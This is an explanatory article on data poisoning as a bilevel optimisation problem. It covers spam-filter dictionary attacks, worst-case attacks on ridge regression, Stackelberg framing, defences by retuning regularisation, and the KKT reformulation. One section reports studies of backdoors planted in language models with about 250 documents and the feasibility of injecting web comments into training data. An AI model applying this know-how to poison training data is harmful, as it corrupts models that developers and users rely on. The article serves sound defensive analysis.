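# Data Poisoning as a Bilevel Optimisation Problem and Its KKT Single-Level Reformulation

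## What is data poisoning, and what does a reader need to know about fitting a model?

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model in which the attacker adds or alters training examples to change how the trained model behaves. An evasion attack instead alters an input to a model that has already been trained. A training example that the attacker has added or altered is called a poisoning point, and the rest of the training set is the clean data. The budget is the limit on how many examples the attacker may add or change, or by how much.

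In 2008, for example, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a popular open-source spam filter, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*. They imagined an organisation that retrains the filter every week or so on all the mail its users receive, so anyone can contribute training examples by sending them mail. The attacker could write the body of a message but not its headers, and every attack message entered the training set correctly labelled as spam.

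The spam filter SpamBayes gives each word a score. Before smoothing, the score is the share of spam messages that contain the word, divided by the sum of that share and the share of legitimate messages that contain it. In a training set of 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, a rare word that occurs in five legitimate messages and no spam has a score of 0. If an attacker adds 101 spam messages that each contain the whole English dictionary, the word occurs in about 2% of spam and 0.1% of legitimate mail, and its score jumps to about 0.95. The same happens to thousands of other words at once, so ordinary mail starts to look like spam. In experiments by Nelson and colleagues, 101 such messages in a training set of about 10,000 made the filter useless to most users. The messages were enormous, however, and about 200 of them held roughly seven times as many words as all the clean mail together.

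The best attack on this filter can be found without a search. The words' scores do not interact, and raising one word's score never lowers a message's spam score, so the ideal attack message contains every word that might appear in the victim's legitimate mail. Most learners are more complex. In the models described below, one new example can change all the weights at once, so finding the best attack takes substantial computation.

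### Kinds of attack

The dictionary attack is *untargeted*, meaning it lowers accuracy overall. A *targeted* attack aims to change particular predictions and leave the rest alone. Nelson and colleagues give the example of a contractor who wants a rival's bid to be filtered as spam, and so sends the victim spam full of the rival's company name, products and staff. In their test, which used 300 attack messages against an inbox of 5,000, an attacker who guessed only 30% of the words in the target message changed how the filter classified 60% of the targets. Surveys such as *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) list *backdoor* attacks separately. A backdoored model behaves normally unless its input contains a trigger, such as an odd phrase, that the attacker planted in the training data.

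Attacks also differ in what the attacker can touch:

- **Adding points.** The attacker contributes whole new examples, as with the spam, or with the fake users who submit product ratings to a recommendation system. The budget is a number of examples.
- **Altering features.** The attacker changes the content of existing examples and leaves their labels alone, for instance by shifting the pixels of a photograph slightly. The budget usually limits how far each example may move.
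- **Flipping labels.** The attacker changes only the labels. Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024), in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, let the attacker flip a fraction $\epsilon$ of the $m$ labels, rounded down to a whole number. On a small social network that researchers often use as a test case, a single flip cut the accuracy of one neural network by 50%.

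Features usually vary continuously, but labels in a classification task take only discrete values, so the two cases need different mathematics later on.

### Fitting a model

A training set holds $n$ examples $(x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_n, y_n)$. Each $x_i$ is a feature vector, a list of $d$ numbers that describes the example, and $y_i$ is its label. The textbook *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) describes a common choice for classifying e-mail as spam. The vector $x_i$ has one entry for every word in the language, equal to 1 if the word occurs in the message and 0 otherwise, and $y_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$ depending on whether the message is spam.

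A linear model consists of a weight vector $w$, also of length $d$, and computes the score $w^\top x = w_1 x_1 + \dots + w_d x_d$ for an input $x$ with entries $x_1, \dots, x_d$. In regression, where labels are real numbers, the score is the prediction. In classification, where labels are $+1$ or $-1$, the sign of the score is the prediction. (Appending a feature that always equals 1 gives the model a constant offset, so $w$ alone suffices.)

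Training means choosing $w$. A loss function $\ell$ measures how badly the model does on one example, and the learner looks for the weights that minimise the total loss plus a regularisation term:

$$\min_{w} \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(w; x_i, y_i) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2 .$$

Here $\|w\|^2 = w_1^2 + \dots + w_d^2$, and $\lambda > 0$ is a constant that the person training the model fixes beforehand. A larger $\lambda$ keeps the weights smaller. Bubeck (2014), in *Convex Optimization*, writes many standard learners in this form. Three of them recur in poisoning research, and they differ only in the loss.

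**Ridge regression** uses the squared error, for real-valued labels:

$$\min_{w} \; \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (w^\top x_i - y_i)^2 + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2 .$$

**Regularised logistic regression** uses the logistic loss, for labels $y_i \in \{-1, +1\}$:

$$\min_{w} \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\!\left(1 + e^{-y_i w^\top x_i}\right) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2 .$$

**The support vector machine (SVM)** uses the hinge loss, for the same labels:

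$$\min_{w} \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max\!\left(0,\; 1 - y_i w^\top x_i\right) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2 .$$

Both classification losses depend on the margin $y_i w^\top x_i$, which is positive when the model classifies example $i$ correctly and grows as $x_i$ moves further onto the correct side of the decision boundary. The logistic loss falls smoothly towards zero as the margin grows but never reaches it. The hinge loss is zero once the margin reaches 1 and rises in a straight line as the margin falls below that, so its graph has a corner at 1. The hinge loss is a tractable substitute for the number of mistakes, which is NP-hard to minimise, meaning that nobody knows an efficient method that works in every case.

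The *gradient* of a function $f$ at $w$, written $\nabla f(w)$, is the vector of its partial derivatives. It points in the direction in which $f$ rises fastest. If $f$ is differentiable and $w$ is free to take any value, the gradient is zero at a minimum, because otherwise a small step against the gradient would lower $f$ further. For ridge regression the gradient is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} (w^\top x_i - y_i)\,x_i + \lambda w .$$

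With a single feature, setting this to zero gives the fitted weight outright:

$$w = \frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\sum_i x_i^2 + \lambda} .$$

Suppose the clean data are the two points $(1, 1)$ and $(2, 2)$, with $\lambda = 1$. The fitted weight is $5/6$, or about 0.83, so the model correctly predicts that the label rises with the feature. An attacker then adds the poisoning point $(3, -3)$. This point contributes $-9$ to the numerator, compared with $+5$ from the clean pair, and the weight becomes $-4/15$, or about $-0.27$, so the model now predicts that the label falls as the feature rises.

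### Convexity and optima

A function $f$ is *convex* if its graph never rises above the straight line between any two of its points. In symbols, for all $u$ and $v$ and every $t$ between 0 and 1,

$$f(tu + (1-t)v) \le t f(u) + (1-t) f(v).$$

It is *strongly convex* with constant $\mu > 0$ if it stays below that line by a definite amount:

$$f(tu + (1-t)v) \le t f(u) + (1-t) f(v) - \frac{\mu}{2}\,t(1-t)\|u - v\|^2 .$$

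A strongly convex function cannot have two minimisers. If $u$ and $v$ were different points with the same lowest value, the inequality with $t = 1/2$ would put $f$ at their midpoint at least $\frac{\mu}{8}\|u-v\|^2$ below that value, which is a contradiction. Garrigos and Gower (2023), in *Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods*, state that a continuous strongly convex function has exactly one minimiser. They also show that a function is strongly convex with constant $\mu$ exactly when it is a convex function plus $\frac{\mu}{2}\|w\|^2$. The squared, logistic and hinge losses are all convex in $w$, so the regularisation term makes each training problem strongly convex with constant $\lambda$. Each training set therefore leads to exactly one fitted model.

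Without the regularisation term, the training problem may have many minimisers or none. Plain least squares, which is ridge regression with $\lambda = 0$, is strongly convex only if different weight vectors always give different predictions on the training set. This fails whenever there are more features than examples, and then infinitely many weight vectors fit equally well. If some linear model classifies every training example correctly, scaling up its weights always lowers the logistic loss, so unregularised logistic regression has no minimiser, as the textbook *Online Learning* (2019) points out. In either case, an attacker could not tell which model a given set of poisoning points would produce.

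A *local optimum* is a solution that no nearby choice beats. A *global optimum* is one that no permitted choice beats. For convex functions the two coincide, and Bubeck gives a short proof. Let $u$ be a local minimum and $v$ any other point. For a small enough step $t$ from $u$ towards $v$,

$$f(u) \le f((1-t)u + tv) \le (1-t) f(u) + t f(v),$$

where the first inequality holds because $u$ is a local minimum and the second because $f$ is convex. Rearranging gives $f(u) \le f(v)$. A method that only ever walks downhill can thus find the best linear model.

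Without convexity, this guarantee does not hold in general, though some non-convex functions still satisfy it. Garrigos and Gower give the example $f(t) = t^2 + 3\sin^2 t$, which is not convex but has a zero derivative only at its global minimum. Each non-convex problem therefore has to be examined separately. The training loss of a neural network is generally non-convex. The attacker's problem of choosing poisoning points is usually non-convex too, even when the learner's problem is convex, as in ridge regression.

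### Evidence that poisoning is practicable

Training models on data from the open web has made data poisoning a more pressing threat. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues (2024) showed that an attacker could buy expired web domains to which public datasets still pointed, and so control what later users would download. The review *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) gives the price as about $60 for 0.01% of LAION-400M, a large collection of captioned images. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, found that for some backdoors an attacker needs about the same number of poisoned documents whatever the model's size. Many researchers had assumed that an attacker needs a fixed percentage of the data, and so expected scale to protect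 the largest models. The team trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each document contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then random gibberish. With 250 documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, although the largest had seen more than twenty times as much clean data as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. With 100 documents the attack failed. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant.

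An attacker must also get the documents into the training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance of doing this by posting comments on web pages. About 3.4% of the pages they sampled had comments, 72% of injected comments survived text extraction, and 5.5% of those passed developers' filters for poor data. Together, these give a 0.13% chance per page, so planting 250 documents would take attempts on roughly 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated posting. The estimate comes from simulated injections and one public filtering pipeline. Graf and colleagues also trained models on text that included comments favouring one company over a rival, with these comments making up 0.1% of the text. Answers from their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, favoured the promoted company 19 percentage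 points more often than a clean model's did. After instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, the difference was only 2.6 points.

Poisoning also lowers a model's overall quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse language models predict clean text as the poisoned fraction $\varepsilon$ of their training data grows. The damage was roughly proportional to $\varepsilon^a$, where $a$ was not a whole number. They also proved that if the losses are smooth, the clean optimum is well behaved and the kind of poison stays fixed, the damage generally grows as $\varepsilon^2$ when $\varepsilon$ is small. This result therefore does not explain the exponent they measured in language models.

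All of these experiments measure attacks that somebody picked. Souly and colleagues filled their documents with random tokens, and Graf and colleagues wrote their comments by hand, but neither team searched for the most harmful documents that the budget allowed. A successful attack gives a lower bound on the possible damage, since it shows that 250 documents are enough for that backdoor in those models. The failure with 100 documents doesn't give an upper bound, because a better-designed set of 100 might have worked. An upper bound requires the worst attack, which is the permitted set of poisoning points that does the most harm once the learner has fitted its model to them. Finding that set is a bilevel optimisation problem, in which one minimisation is nested inside another. In *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) regard other ways of constructing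 poison as heuristics for solving this problem.

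## How does choosing training points become a leader-follower problem?

Finding the worst attack requires specifying what the attacker may do, how the attacker measures harm, and how the learner responds. In the bilevel formulation, the attacker's choices and goal form an outer optimisation problem, the *upper level*. The learner's response is a constraint on that problem, and it forms the *lower level* because it is itself a minimisation.

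### The pieces of the problem

Let $D_0$ be the clean data, with $n$ examples. The attacker has a budget of $q$ poisoning points and chooses the set $P = \{(x^p_1, y^p_1), \dots, (x^p_q, y^p_q)\}$. The points must belong to a permitted set $\Phi$, which excludes examples that could not occur in real data. For example, if the features are the pixels of a greyscale image, each must lie between 0 and 1. *Generating Poisoning Attacks Against Ridge Regression Models with Categorical Features* (Guedes-Ayala, Schewe and colleagues, 2025) also handles categorical features, such as the neighbourhood of a house. Each neighbourhood has its own column, and exactly one of these columns must equal 1 and the rest 0, so a house cannot be half in one neighbourhood and half in another. Like most work on this problem, the paper fixes the labels of the poisoning points in advance and optimises only the features.

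The attacker's objective $A(w)$ is a number that depends on the fitted weights. For an untargeted attack, it is usually the model's loss on clean data, which the attacker tries to maximise. Guedes-Ayala and colleagues use the mean squared error on the clean training examples. *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2023) uses the loss on a separate set of clean examples. For a targeted attack, $A$ would be the loss on the chosen targets, computed with the labels the attacker wants the model to give them, and the attacker would minimise it.

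Write $L(D, w)$ for the learner's training objective on a dataset $D$, which is the total loss plus the regularisation term. The untargeted attack is then

$$\max_{P \in \Phi} \; A(w^*) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w^* \in \arg\min_{w} \; L(D_0 \cup P, \, w).$$

The expression $\arg\min$ stands for the set of weight vectors that attain the minimum. The attacker's objective contains $w^*$, which the attacker can influence only through $P$. Without the constraint, the attacker would choose the worst possible weights, even if no permitted poisoning points could produce them. The constraint means that testing a single candidate $P$ requires training a model. The search space can also be large. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues optimised 350 poisoned images at a time, each with 784 pixels, for a total of 274,400 numbers.

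The small ridge regression from the previous section shows how the two levels interact. The clean data are $(1, 1)$ and $(2, 2)$, with $\lambda = 1$. Suppose the attacker may add one point with label $-3$ and any feature value $x$ between 0 and 10. The learner's response has a closed form:

$$w^*(x) = \frac{5 - 3x}{6 + x^2}.$$

The mean squared error on the two clean points is $A = \frac{5}{2}(1 - w^*)^2$. The table gives $w^*$ and $A$, along with the lowest value of the learner's training objective.

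| Poisoning feature $x$ | Fitted weight $w^*$ | Error on clean data | Learner's training objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.83 | 0.07 | 4.92 |
| 3 | −0.27 | 4.01 | 6.47 |
| 4.63 | −0.32 | 4.38 | 5.56 |
| 10 | −0.24 | 3.82 | 4.05 |

The best attack is at $x \approx 4.63$, well inside the permitted range. A point further out pulls harder on the line, but a less steep line can reach it. At $x = 10$, a slope of $-0.3$ fits the label $-3$ exactly. The most extreme point, $x = 10$, does less harm than $x = 3$, so to find the best point the attacker has to work out how the learner will respond to each possible one.

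### Mei and Zhu's general form

Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, gave a formulation that covers both added and altered data. The attacker turns the original dataset $D_0$ into a dataset $D$ from a permitted collection $\mathbb{D}$, and solves

$$\min_{D \in \mathbb{D},\; w} \; R_A(w) + E_A(D, D_0) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{v} \{\, L(D, v) : g(v) \le 0,\; h(v) = 0 \,\}.$$

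The function $R_A$ is the attacker's *risk*, which is low when the fitted model suits the attacker. If the attacker has a target model $\bar{w}$, the risk can be the distance $\|w - \bar{w}\|$. The function $E_A$ is the attacker's *effort*, which grows with the size of the changes. When the attacker alters features, $E_A$ can be the Frobenius norm of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The functions $g$ and $h$ express any constraints on the learner's weights. The loss-maximising attack above is the special case in which $R_A = -A$, $E_A = 0$, and $\mathbb{D}$ contains every dataset of the form $D_0 \cup P$ with $P \in \Phi$.

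There are thus two ways to limit the attacker. The collection $\mathbb{D}$ imposes a hard limit, such as at most $B$ changed examples. The effort term penalises changes, which Mei and Zhu justify by the attacker's wish to avoid detection. An attacker who faces only a hard limit has no reason to stop before reaching it if further changes would help. With an effort penalty, the attacker stops when the added penalty for a further change would exceed its benefit, so the size of the attack depends on how heavily the objective weighs effort against risk. Claims about "the optimal attack" in papers that penalise effort therefore depend on that weighting and do not establish the most damage possible under a fixed budget.

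The formulation came from *machine teaching*, the study of how to design the best lesson for a student when the teacher knows how that student learns. The teacher picks examples that lead the student to a particular model. An attacker with a target model solves the same problem for a different purpose. Mei and Zhu also derived an algorithm from the learner's optimality conditions and tested it on three kinds of linear model.

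### Who moves first

Economists call this a *Stackelberg game*, after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who described it in 1934. A *leader* moves first, and a *follower* sees the move and responds. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of models whose predictions change the data they later receive, gives the example of a company that decides how much to produce before its competitors do. The company has a reason to model its competitors' responses and consider them when choosing its quantity. In data poisoning, the attacker is the leader and the learner is the follower, responding by fitting its model.

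The attacker gains from poisoning only because the learner trains after the attacker has moved. In a simultaneous game, neither player sees the other's move before choosing, and the usual solution is a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of moves such that neither player gains by changing only their own. In Mei and Zhu's objective, the data affect the attacker's risk only through the fitted weights, so an attacker who treats the weights as fixed can't gain by altering the data. If the objective penalises the effort of altering the data, the attacker's best move is to leave them alone, and the only Nash equilibrium is no attack. If it doesn't, every poisoning point is equally good for fixed weights, and each row of the table above is an equilibrium, including the harmless one at $x = 0$.

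The leader in the example can choose its preferred equilibrium, at $x \approx 4.63$. This advantage extends beyond the example. *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* (2023) cites a result by von Stengel and Zamir that a leader's best commitment gives it at least as much utility as any Nash equilibrium of the same game, and often more.

In a *zero-sum* game, one player's loss is exactly the other's gain. Poisoning is usually not zero-sum, because the attacker scores the model on clean data while the learner minimises a regularised loss on the contaminated data. In the table, moving the poisoning point from 3 to 4.63 raises the error on clean data from 4.01 to 4.38 and lowers the learner's training objective from 6.47 to 5.56, so both players do better by their own measures. A low training loss is therefore not evidence that an attack has failed.

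#### When the learner leads

Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, put the players in the opposite order in a model of evasion rather than poisoning. In their game, an e-mail provider commits to a spam filter, and senders then change their future messages to get past it. The provider must choose weights that will still work after the senders have adapted.

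Brückner and Scheffer trained each filter on 400 messages and tested it on later mail from four collections. Their Stackelberg model with a logistic loss for the senders did significantly better than an ordinary SVM in 69 comparisons and significantly worse in 6. Against a model based on a Nash equilibrium, it did significantly better in 16 and significantly worse in 14. Anticipating the senders therefore improved accuracy on this mail, but the order of moves made little difference.

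They also objected to earlier models in which the attacker leads. They argued that an attacker who reveals how the data will change before the learner chooses a model "contradicts the intuition of an adversarial model-building problem", since the learner could then train for the changed data. This is a good objection to models of evasion, but it does not apply to poisoning. A poisoned learner doesn't know which examples the attacker chose, or that there was an attack, so it minimises its loss on a mixture that no longer represents the inputs it will meet in use. Moving second helps a player who understands the first move, but the follower in a poisoning model only applies a fixed training rule. A spam filter retrained every week is exposed to both attacks, since attackers can poison its training data before each round and evade the filter afterwards.

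### When the learner has several optima

The constraint $w^* \in \arg\min L$ leaves a gap if the learner's objective has more than one minimiser. The attacker's payoff may depend on which one the training procedure returns, and the formulation has to settle this. Let $S(P)$ be the set of minimisers for poisoning points $P$. The *optimistic* version assumes that ties go the leader's way:

$$\max_{P \in \Phi} \; \max_{w \in S(P)} A(w).$$

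The *pessimistic* version assumes that they go against the leader:

$$\max_{P \in \Phi} \; \min_{w \in S(P)} A(w).$$

The optimistic and pessimistic values can differ enormously. One example is least squares without regularisation, with two features and a training set made up of copies of a single point with features $(1, 1)$ and label 1. Every weight vector with $w_1 + w_2 = 1$ fits this set perfectly. Suppose the attacker's objective is the squared error on a clean example with features $(1, 0)$ and label 1, which equals $(w_1 - 1)^2$. The pessimistic value is 0, because $w = (1, 0)$ minimises the training loss. The optimistic value is infinite, because $w_1$ can be arbitrarily large if $w_2 = 1 - w_1$.

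"Optimistic" and "pessimistic" describe the leader's point of view, and the leader here is the attacker, so a defender who wants an upper bound on the damage needs the optimistic version. Mei and Zhu's formulation is optimistic because it minimises over $D$ and $w$ together, which lets the attacker pick among the learner's minimisers. Brückner and Scheffer's is pessimistic because their leader, the learner, assumes that among equally good responses the senders will choose the one that hurts the filter most.

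Regularisation with $\lambda > 0$ makes the training objective strongly convex for all three linear learners, so $S(P)$ contains exactly one weight vector and the inner maximum and minimum are equal. In the two-feature example, if the training set holds $m$ copies of the data point, the unique solution is $w_1 = w_2 = m/(2m + \lambda)$. Guedes-Ayala and colleagues use the uniqueness of the ridge solution to avoid having to choose between minimisers. Neural networks have no such guarantee, so it again matters which minimiser the training procedure reaches.

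### What the hardness results imply

Papers on poisoning often note that bilevel problems are NP-hard. Jeroslow (1985) proved this for the simplest kind, in which both objectives and all constraints are linear. *New Branch-and-Bound Rules for Linear Bilevel Programming* (Hansen, Jaumard and Savard, 1992) strengthened the result by showing that linear bilevel problems are *strongly* NP-hard, which means that they remain hard even if all the numbers in them are small. Unless P = NP, no algorithm solves every such problem in polynomial time.

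These theorems cover bilevel problems in general, of which poisoning problems are a small part. Special cases of a hard problem can be easy, so the theorems don't show that poisoning is hard. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues write that solving their poisoning problem is strongly NP-hard, but they cite Bard's textbook on general bilevel optimisation. A proof for poisoning would have to show that poisoning problems can encode some problem already known to be hard.

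Jeroslow's problems also differ from the attack on ridge regression in that they need constraints in the lower level, since a linear function without constraints has no minimum unless it is constant. Brückner and Scheffer trace the main difficulty of their bilevel problem to such constraints. Ridge regression and logistic regression have no constraints in the lower level, which is a smooth function with a single minimum. Poisoning them is difficult because the attacker's variables multiply the learner's weights, a case the linear theorems do not cover.

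A bilevel problem with this kind of product can sometimes be solved efficiently. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Algorithms for Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss*, studied a game in which the learner commits to a linear model, and each data provider then shifts its own features to bring the prediction closer to the label it prefers, with a penalty proportional to the squared size of the shift. Each provider's best response has a closed form, and substituting it leaves a single non-convex problem in the weights. Wang and colleagues proved that this problem is equivalent to a convex one, which standard solvers can solve to global optimality in polynomial time. Their fastest version ran up to 20,000 times faster than the previous exact method. The learner leads in this game, so the result doesn't give an efficient algorithm for poisoning.

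We also can't infer much about a particular instance from worst-case hardness. The attack above with one poisoning feature, for example, needs only the quadratic formula. NP-hardness is a reason to doubt claims that a method finds the best attack quickly on every dataset, but not a reason to give up on proving that an attack is optimal for a particular dataset.

### What the attacker has to know

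A leader needs enough information to predict the follower's response. In Brückner and Scheffer's game the learner leads, so it has to know the senders' costs and options, as *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), a review of Bayesian approaches, points out. In poisoning the attacker leads, and needs the clean data, the features, the loss and the regularisation constant to compute $w^*$. Few real attackers have all of these. Mei and Zhu call full knowledge of the learning algorithm "a strong assumption" and offer it as a starting point. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues consider it unrealistic in most cases, but necessary for analysing the worst case.

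Assuming that the attacker knows everything covers the worst case. A fully informed attacker can choose any set of points that a less informed one could, so a limit on the damage it can do also holds for every attacker with the same budget and permitted set. Security engineers have another reason to like this assumption, since a defence that relies on secrecy fails once the secret leaks.

However, this argument supports only upper bounds on the damage. Many published attacks are found by a search that uses full knowledge but may miss the best attack, so the damage they do is only a lower bound on the worst case. That damage also doesn't predict what a real attacker would achieve, because a real attacker would know less.

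The other objection is that a defender who plans for the worst case may give up accuracy for protection nobody needs. This happens if the defender guards against an attacker who knows every training example, but real attackers know only the general kind of model. How much of the protection is unnecessary depends on how quickly attacks weaken as attackers know less. Limited knowledge was not a reliable barrier to the targeted attack on SpamBayes, which often worked even when the attacker could guess only a minority of the words in the target message.

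In the ridge example, the attacker also loses little by not knowing the regularisation constant. Suppose the learner uses $\lambda = 20$ but the attacker believes that $\lambda = 1$, and so places the point at 4.63. The error on clean data is then 3.55, compared with 3.70 if the attacker had known the true value and placed the point at 6.94.

*Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* shows that in Stackelberg games generally, when a leader has to infer the follower's objective, the follower can exploit the leader by behaving as if it had a different one. In poisoning, a defender might therefore go beyond keeping the learner secret and mislead the attacker into optimising against the wrong model.

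### When the learner retunes its regularisation

So far $\lambda$ has been a constant. It is a *hyperparameter*, a quantity that the person training the model sets before fitting the weights. In practice, people choose hyperparameters by trying several values and keeping the one that works best on data held out from training. Poisoning can change which value works best, so a model of the attack that holds $\lambda$ fixed leaves out part of the learner's response.

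In the ridge example with $\lambda = 1$, the best attack raises the error on clean data from 0.07 to 4.38. With $\lambda = 20$, the error rises from 1.6 to 3.70. Stronger regularisation limits the damage, but it also makes the model worse when there is no attack. As $\lambda$ grows, the weight shrinks towards 0 and the error approaches 2.5 with or without poisoning. A defender who could measure the damage on clean data would therefore want a small $\lambda$ when there is no attack and a very large one under this attack.

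Carnerero-Cano and colleagues built this adjustment into the bilevel problem. They assume that the defender has a small validation set $V$ of trusted, clean examples and uses it to choose $\lambda$. The attacker knows $V$ as well and tries to maximise the loss on it:

$$\min_{\lambda} \; \max_{P \in \Phi} \; L_V(w^*) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w^* \in \arg\min_{w} \; L_\lambda(D_0 \cup P, \, w).$$

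Here $L_V$ is the validation loss and $L_\lambda$ is the training objective with regularisation constant $\lambda$. The contest over $\lambda$ and $P$ is zero-sum because both sides now use $L_V$, although the weights still come from optimising $L_\lambda$.

Read literally, the formula has the defender choose $\lambda$ before the attacker chooses the points. If the defender retunes $\lambda$ after the attack, the order reverses and the maximum moves to the outside. The reverse order can only give the same damage or less, because a player never loses by moving second with full knowledge of the other's choice, so the formula is cautious from the defender's side. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues updated the points and $\lambda$ together in small gradient steps, rather than solving the problem in either order, to look for a balance where neither side can gain by a small change.

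#### The experiments

The experiments tested the approach on three two-class tasks: handwritten zeros against eights, trousers against pullovers, and aeroplanes against frogs. Each task had 5,000 training images and a trusted validation set of 500 images, except the aeroplanes and frogs task, which had 1,000 validation images. The attacker replaced up to 1,750 training images, or 35%, in batches of 350. Each result is an average over ten random splits of the data.

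For logistic regression, they compared four ways of setting $\lambda$:

- **No regularisation.** The attack raised the test error sharply.
- **A value tuned on clean data and then held fixed.** The test error again rose sharply. This is the setting that earlier studies of regularisation under attack had used.
- **A very large fixed value.** The test error rose only moderately under attack, but it was higher than in the other settings when there was no attack, especially for the aeroplanes and frogs.
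- **A value learned on the trusted set during the attack.** The rise was moderate, and under heavy poisoning the error was close to that of the very large fixed value. Without an attack, the model did about as well as the unregularised one.

The learned value of $\lambda$ rose with the share of poisoned data and then levelled off. The pattern was similar for $L_1$ regularisation, which penalises the absolute values of the weights instead of their squares, and for small neural networks with two hidden layers. Retuning helped the neural networks even more than it helped logistic regression. *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* concludes that studies with a fixed $\lambda$ underestimate how well regularisation can work.

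An earlier version of the study, *Regularisation Can Mitigate Poisoning Attacks* (2020), measures the effect on a neural network that distinguished dogs from fish, using only 512 training and 171 validation examples. With very weak regularisation, the test error reached 12% when 16.6% of the training data was poisoned. When the regularisation was retuned, the error rose moderately and levelled off at a poisoned share of about 10%.

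The benefit depends on the trusted set. Ordinary cross-validation, which repeatedly splits the training data and holds out one part, could not replace it, because the held-out parts would contain poison too. *Regularization Can Help Mitigate Poisoning Attacks... with the Right Hyperparameters* (2021) advises organisations that train on untrusted data to readjust their hyperparameters regularly, but how well this works depends on the quality of the data they use to do it. A larger trusted set does not always help, since the attacker in these experiments could see it and optimise against it. With retuning, a smaller set gave a lower test error on the digits and clothes but a higher one on the aeroplanes and frogs.

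The team found all of the attacks by following gradients, which can miss the worst attack, so the measured errors are lower bounds on the possible damage in every setting. The search against the retuned learner had to adjust the poisoning points while $\lambda$ was changing too, so some of the apparent gain in robustness could come from weaker attacks, and we can't tell from the experiments how much.

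## How do the learner's optimality conditions replace the lower level?

Standard optimisation solvers accept equations and inequalities as constraints, but not $w^* \in \arg\min_w L(D_0 \cup P, w)$, which requires $w^*$ to minimise another function. If the learner's problem is convex, its optimality conditions express this requirement as equations and inequalities. The attacker's problem then becomes an ordinary single-level problem with both the poisoning points and the weights as decision variables.

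### Learners without constraints

A differentiable function has a zero gradient at any unconstrained minimum. For a convex function the converse also holds, because its graph never falls below its tangents:

$$L(D, v) \ge L(D, w) + \nabla_w L(D, w)^\top (v - w) \quad \text{for every } v.$$

If the gradient at $w$ is zero, the last term vanishes and no $v$ does better than $w$. So for a convex, differentiable learner without constraints,

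$$w \in \arg\min_{v} L(D_0 \cup P, v) \quad \Longleftrightarrow \quad \nabla_w L(D_0 \cup P, w) = 0 .$$

The right-hand side is a system of $d$ equations, one for each weight. In the experiment with 350 poisoned images of 784 pixels, the attacker has 274,400 variables, and the reformulation would add only 784 weights and 784 equations (plus one of each for an offset). A solver need not train a model for every candidate attack, because it can try points and weights that violate the equations as long as the final ones satisfy them.

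The same replacement is common in other fields. *Bilevel methods for image reconstruction* (2021) describes it for problems in which the upper level tunes a reconstruction method and the lower level computes the image.

#### Ridge regression

The poisoning points enter the ridge gradient in the same way as the clean examples: each contributes its residual (the prediction minus the label) times its feature vector. Setting the gradient to zero gives the single-level problem:

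$$
\begin{aligned}
\max_{P \in \Phi,\; w} \quad & \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (w^\top x_i - y_i)^2 \\
\text{subject to} \quad & \sum_{i=1}^{n} (w^\top x_i - y_i)\,x_i + \sum_{k=1}^{q} (w^\top x^p_k - y^p_k)\,x^p_k + \lambda w = 0 .
\end{aligned}
$$

*Design of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression Using Bilevel Optimization* (2021) formulates a single-level problem of this kind and uses a commercial solver to optimise all the poisoning points at once. Guedes-Ayala and colleagues use a version with an unpenalised offset, which adds one equation requiring the residuals to sum to zero.

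The clean examples are constants, so their part of the constraint is linear in $w$. The poisoning part is not. Its $j$-th component contains the terms

$$w_l \, x^p_{kl} \, x^p_{kj} ,$$

each a product of one weight and two poisoning features, or of a weight and the square of a feature when $l = j$. Adding a variable $r_k = w^\top x^p_k - y^p_k$ for each poisoning point's residual removes these triple products. The constraint then contains the products $r_k x^p_{kj}$, and the definition of $r_k$ contains the products $w_j x^p_{kj}$. Products of two decision variables are called bilinear terms, and there are $2qd$ of them here. Categorical features are easier in one respect. As Guedes-Ayala and colleagues point out, linear constraints can represent the product of a weight and two 0–1 variables exactly. This requires bounds on the weight.

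In the running example with one feature, the whole constraint is $(6 + x^2)\,w + 3x - 5 = 0$. The equation defines a curve in the plane of $x$ and $w$, and the attacker looks for the point on it with the largest error on clean data.

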